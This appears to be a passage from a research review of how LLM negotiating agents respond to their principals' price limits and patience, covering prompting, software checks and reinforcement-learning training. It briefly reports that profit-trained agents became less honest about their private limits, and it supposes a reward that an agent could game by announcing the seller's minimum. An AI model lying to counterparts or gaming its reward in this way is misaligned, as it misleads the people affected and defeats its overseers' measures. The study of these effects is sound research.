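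*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* adds feedback on the deal's value to the agent's prompt. The gain from any price depends on the principal's limit, so this feedback can reflect the limit in every round, which should help a model that miscalculates. But it doesn't show how much more the agent could get, so the price might still stay at $150.

It is also unclear how more reasoning affects responsiveness. Liang and Xu had GPT-5.2 negotiate with its own copy 240 times at each of three reasoning levels: low, medium and high. From low to high, the talks shortened from 2.95 rounds to 2.53, and the buyer's share fell from 41.4% to 36.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. But this share is an average over four patience settings, and the seller was more patient in two of them and the buyer in only one, so a stronger response to patience could have lowered the average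 slightly. Checking this would require the shares for each setting.

### Is it best to tell the agent the truth about patience?

A principal can give its agent a discount factor that doesn't match how much value the principal really loses through delay. Liang and Xu tested which discount factor works best for the principal. They gave one side's agent a discount factor of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4, kept the other side's at 0.9, and valued each deal at the principal's true discount factor. The table shows how many of the nine models did best on average with each choice.

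| True discount factor | Side | Telling the truth | Overstating patience | Understating patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Buyer | 4 | not tested | 5 |
| 0.9 | Seller | 9 | not tested | 0 |
| 0.7 | Buyer | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.7 | Seller | 2 | 7 | 0 |

The results for the five buyers in the first row are surprising, because both agents saw both discount factors. In alternating-offers theory, when the seller opens, the buyer gets 47% of the surplus if both factors are 0.9, but only 19% if the buyer's factor is 0.7 instead. Yet claiming 0.7 earned GPT-4o-mini's buyers an extra $278 per contract and GPT-5-mini's an extra $234, when the available surplus averaged about $1,560.

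Liang and Xu attribute the gains to more agreements, better terms or shorter talks, depending on the model. GPT-4o-mini also had a lot of room to improve. When both factors were 0.9, 54% of its deals lost money for one side, and its buyers averaged only 20% of the surplus. The lower number may have helped simply by moving the model out of a setting it handled badly.

Some of these rankings are probably luck. If the choice made no difference, the truth would rank best for about three of the nine models, so ranking best for four as buyers is hardly more than chance. Ranking best for all nine as sellers is much stronger evidence.

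The sellers' results imply that, for seven of the nine models, a seller would profit most by putting 0.9 in the prompt whether the true figure is 0.9 or 0.7. This is awkward because a seller in more of a hurry would do best to hide that from its own agent, and the deal would then be the same in both cases, apart from chance.

Liang and Xu leave open what happens when both principals choose their prompts this way. In the alternating-offers theory, claiming more patience always raises a side's share and the two sides still agree at once, so both should claim to be almost perfectly patient. In the bicycle example, the limits are $100 and $200, the seller is patient (0.9) and the buyer is very impatient (0.4). If the seller opens, honest prompts should give a price of $193.75. If both principals write 0.99 instead, the price should be $150.25, however impatient the buyer really is.

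Real models would also take longer to agree if the buyer overstated its patience. Across the nine models, talks averaged 2.63 rounds when the buyer's stated discount factor was 0.4 and 3.39 when it was 0.9. For a buyer whose true factor is 0.4, that extra delay alone would roughly halve the value of the deal. If both sides claim the same patience, the model's default share could determine the split.

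### Checking offers with software

A program can check every offer and acceptance against the principal's limit before it goes out, as long as the agent submits prices in a machine-readable form. Liang and Xu recommend automatic profit checks for both parties when the models are weak. These checks would stop loss-making deals whatever their cause.

But this kind of check doesn't stop the agents from defaulting to $150 when the seller's limit is $100 or $140. When the limit is $160, the check blocks a $150 deal, and the agents may then settle at exactly $160, which leaves the seller with no gain.

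A stricter check could make the price follow the seller's minimum more closely. Suppose the program requires a price at least $30 above that minimum. Raising the minimum from $100 to $140 then raises the lowest permitted price from $130 to $170, so the copies can't keep agreeing on $150. But the seller loses every deal in which the buyer's limit is less than $30 above the minimum. Rational bargainers with private limits accept a similar trade-off when they ask for more than their minimum.

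The program could also set the offers itself. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, mention an earlier system that calculated price points with a fixed procedure. They object that such systems take the strategy away from the model. A principal who wants their limit to affect the deal may prefer that, because a formula that starts from the limit will respond to it by design. But a principal with a strong model could get a worse deal this way, since Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than a simple formula in TERMS-Bench.

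### Imitation followed by rewards

Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B in two stages. The models first imitated DeepSeek-R1, then earned rewards by negotiating against GPT-4.1. After each stage, the researchers tested the models against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which the models hadn't negotiated with in training.

| Measure | Opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After rewards |
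|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B buyer's surplus share | GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-8B buyer's surplus share | o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-14B seller's deal rate | GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3-14B seller's deal rate | o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |

Imitation training helped the 8B buyer, which also closed more deals, but hurt the 14B seller. Before training, the seller won about 38% of the surplus available against GPT-4.1, counting failed talks as zero. After training, it won at most 68% of the surplus in completed deals in any price tier, and half its talks failed, so its overall share was at most about 34%.

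Imitation also made the buyer's share more even between cheap and expensive items. Against o3-mini, the untrained 14B buyer's share was 4.7% in the lowest tier and 26.5% in the highest. Imitation reduced this gap from about 22 points to about 9. Bergemann and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model learned to bargain in proportion to an item's value. But the narrower gap, like the stable shares in their tournament, doesn't show that prices followed the principals' limits.

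Results in the lowest tier do suggest that training changed how the agents used their limits. Against o3-mini, the untrained 8B buyer kept only 1.8% of the surplus there, so it paid almost its whole limit, and its prices probably followed that limit very closely. After imitation training, it kept 31.5%. Training can therefore weaken the link between a price and a principal's limit and still serve that principal better.

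The reward stage reversed most of these changes, including the smaller gap between tiers. An agent could earn up to 1.5 of the 2.5 reward points for valid commands and consistent offers. Only the remaining point depended on the agent's share of the surplus, and an agent that walked away earned none of it.

### A reward for surplus alone

Training an agent with rewards doesn't have to weaken its bargaining. Liu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a buyer, with an untrained copy of the same model as the seller. The reward was almost entirely the buyer's share of the surplus. An offer over budget ended the negotiation with the maximum penalty, and software intercepted any move by the seller below its cost.

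The buyer first learned to open with much lower offers, but this caused so many deadlocks that it moderated them. Later in training it opened low again, but now it kept the seller negotiating, and about 90% of talks ended in a deal. On products held back from training, its average share of completed deals rose from 24% to 84%, and its rate of over-budget offers fell from 10.35% to 0.10%.

The trained buyer also did well against GPT-5.4, winning 41% of the surplus, compared with 18% for GPT-5.4 buying from its own copy. The paper gives the same 41% for completed deals and for all talks, which can't be right when a quarter of the talks failed, but the trained buyer leads whichever of the two the figure describes. Its share fell further, from 84% to 13%, when the original seller was told to be stubborn.

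Liu and colleagues print one example of a sale before and after training, for a cologne with a list price of $70, a buyer's budget of $56 and a seller's cost of $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50, then offered $56. The trained buyer opened at $10 and paid $30. If the trained buyer always took 84% of the gap between budget and cost, the price would rise by 16 cents for each extra dollar of budget and by 84 cents for each extra dollar of cost. It may instead have learned to open at some fraction of the list price and push until the seller stopped conceding. Repeating the sale with a budget of $40, and then with a cost of $35, would help show which strategy it learned.

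### Training either side, or both

Miceli-Barone and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether training makes an agent use a limit, although it concerns the other side's limit, not the principal's own. They trained Qwen3-8B to maximize its share of the surplus, using two reinforcement-learning methods, GRPO and CISPO. Trained and untrained versions then faced the same limits. The table shows how far training moved the average price, as a fraction of the surplus, when only one side was trained.

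| Trained side and method | Both know both limits | Only the trained side does | Only the other side does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | −0.31 | −0.45 | −0.19 | −0.21 |
| Buyer, CISPO | −0.29 | −0.46 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| Seller, GRPO | +0.37 | +0.35 | +0.33 | +0.48 |
| Seller, CISPO | +0.48 | +0.47 | +0.43 | +0.49 |

Training helped buyers most in the two conditions where they knew the seller's limit, which suggests that they learned to use that information. Sellers gained about as much without knowing the buyer's limit as with it, so they may mostly have learned to ask for more. When only the seller knew both limits, CISPO-trained sellers got an average price slightly above the buyer's maximum, so the untrained buyers lost money on average. A software check on the buyer's side would have blocked any deal above that maximum.

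Training for profit also made the agents less honest about their limits. On a scale from 0 to 4, the trained buyers' honesty fell by about 0.35 and the trained sellers' by 0.44 or 0.72 in the condition used for training. False claims about private limits are an ethical problem, and they also make it harder to reach a price that reflects both sides' limits.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one set of weights to play both buyer and seller, and the copies didn't settle on an even split. When both limits were private, training moved prices in the seller's favour by 15% of the surplus with GRPO and 23% with CISPO. The limits were the same before and after, so training had shifted the model's default towards sellers.

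The trained copies also closed fewer deals. When only the buyer knew both limits, CISPO training raised the seller's average gain by 15% of the surplus and cut the buyer's by 22%, so their combined gain fell. In the main text, the total loss from joint training is up to 14%, but in the appendix that figure is for trained sellers facing untrained buyers, and the loss for two trained copies is 8%. In one sale of salt, the seller's minimum was $4.52 and the buyer's maximum was $6.17. Two untrained copies agreed on $5.84, while two trained copies agreed on $6.50, which the buyer's copy should have refused.

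Researchers could use the data from Miceli-Barone and colleagues to measure how much the price moves with each limit before and after training. Rewarding that movement directly would be a mistake, because the copy of the model negotiating for the seller could earn the reward just by announcing the seller's minimum and accepting it.
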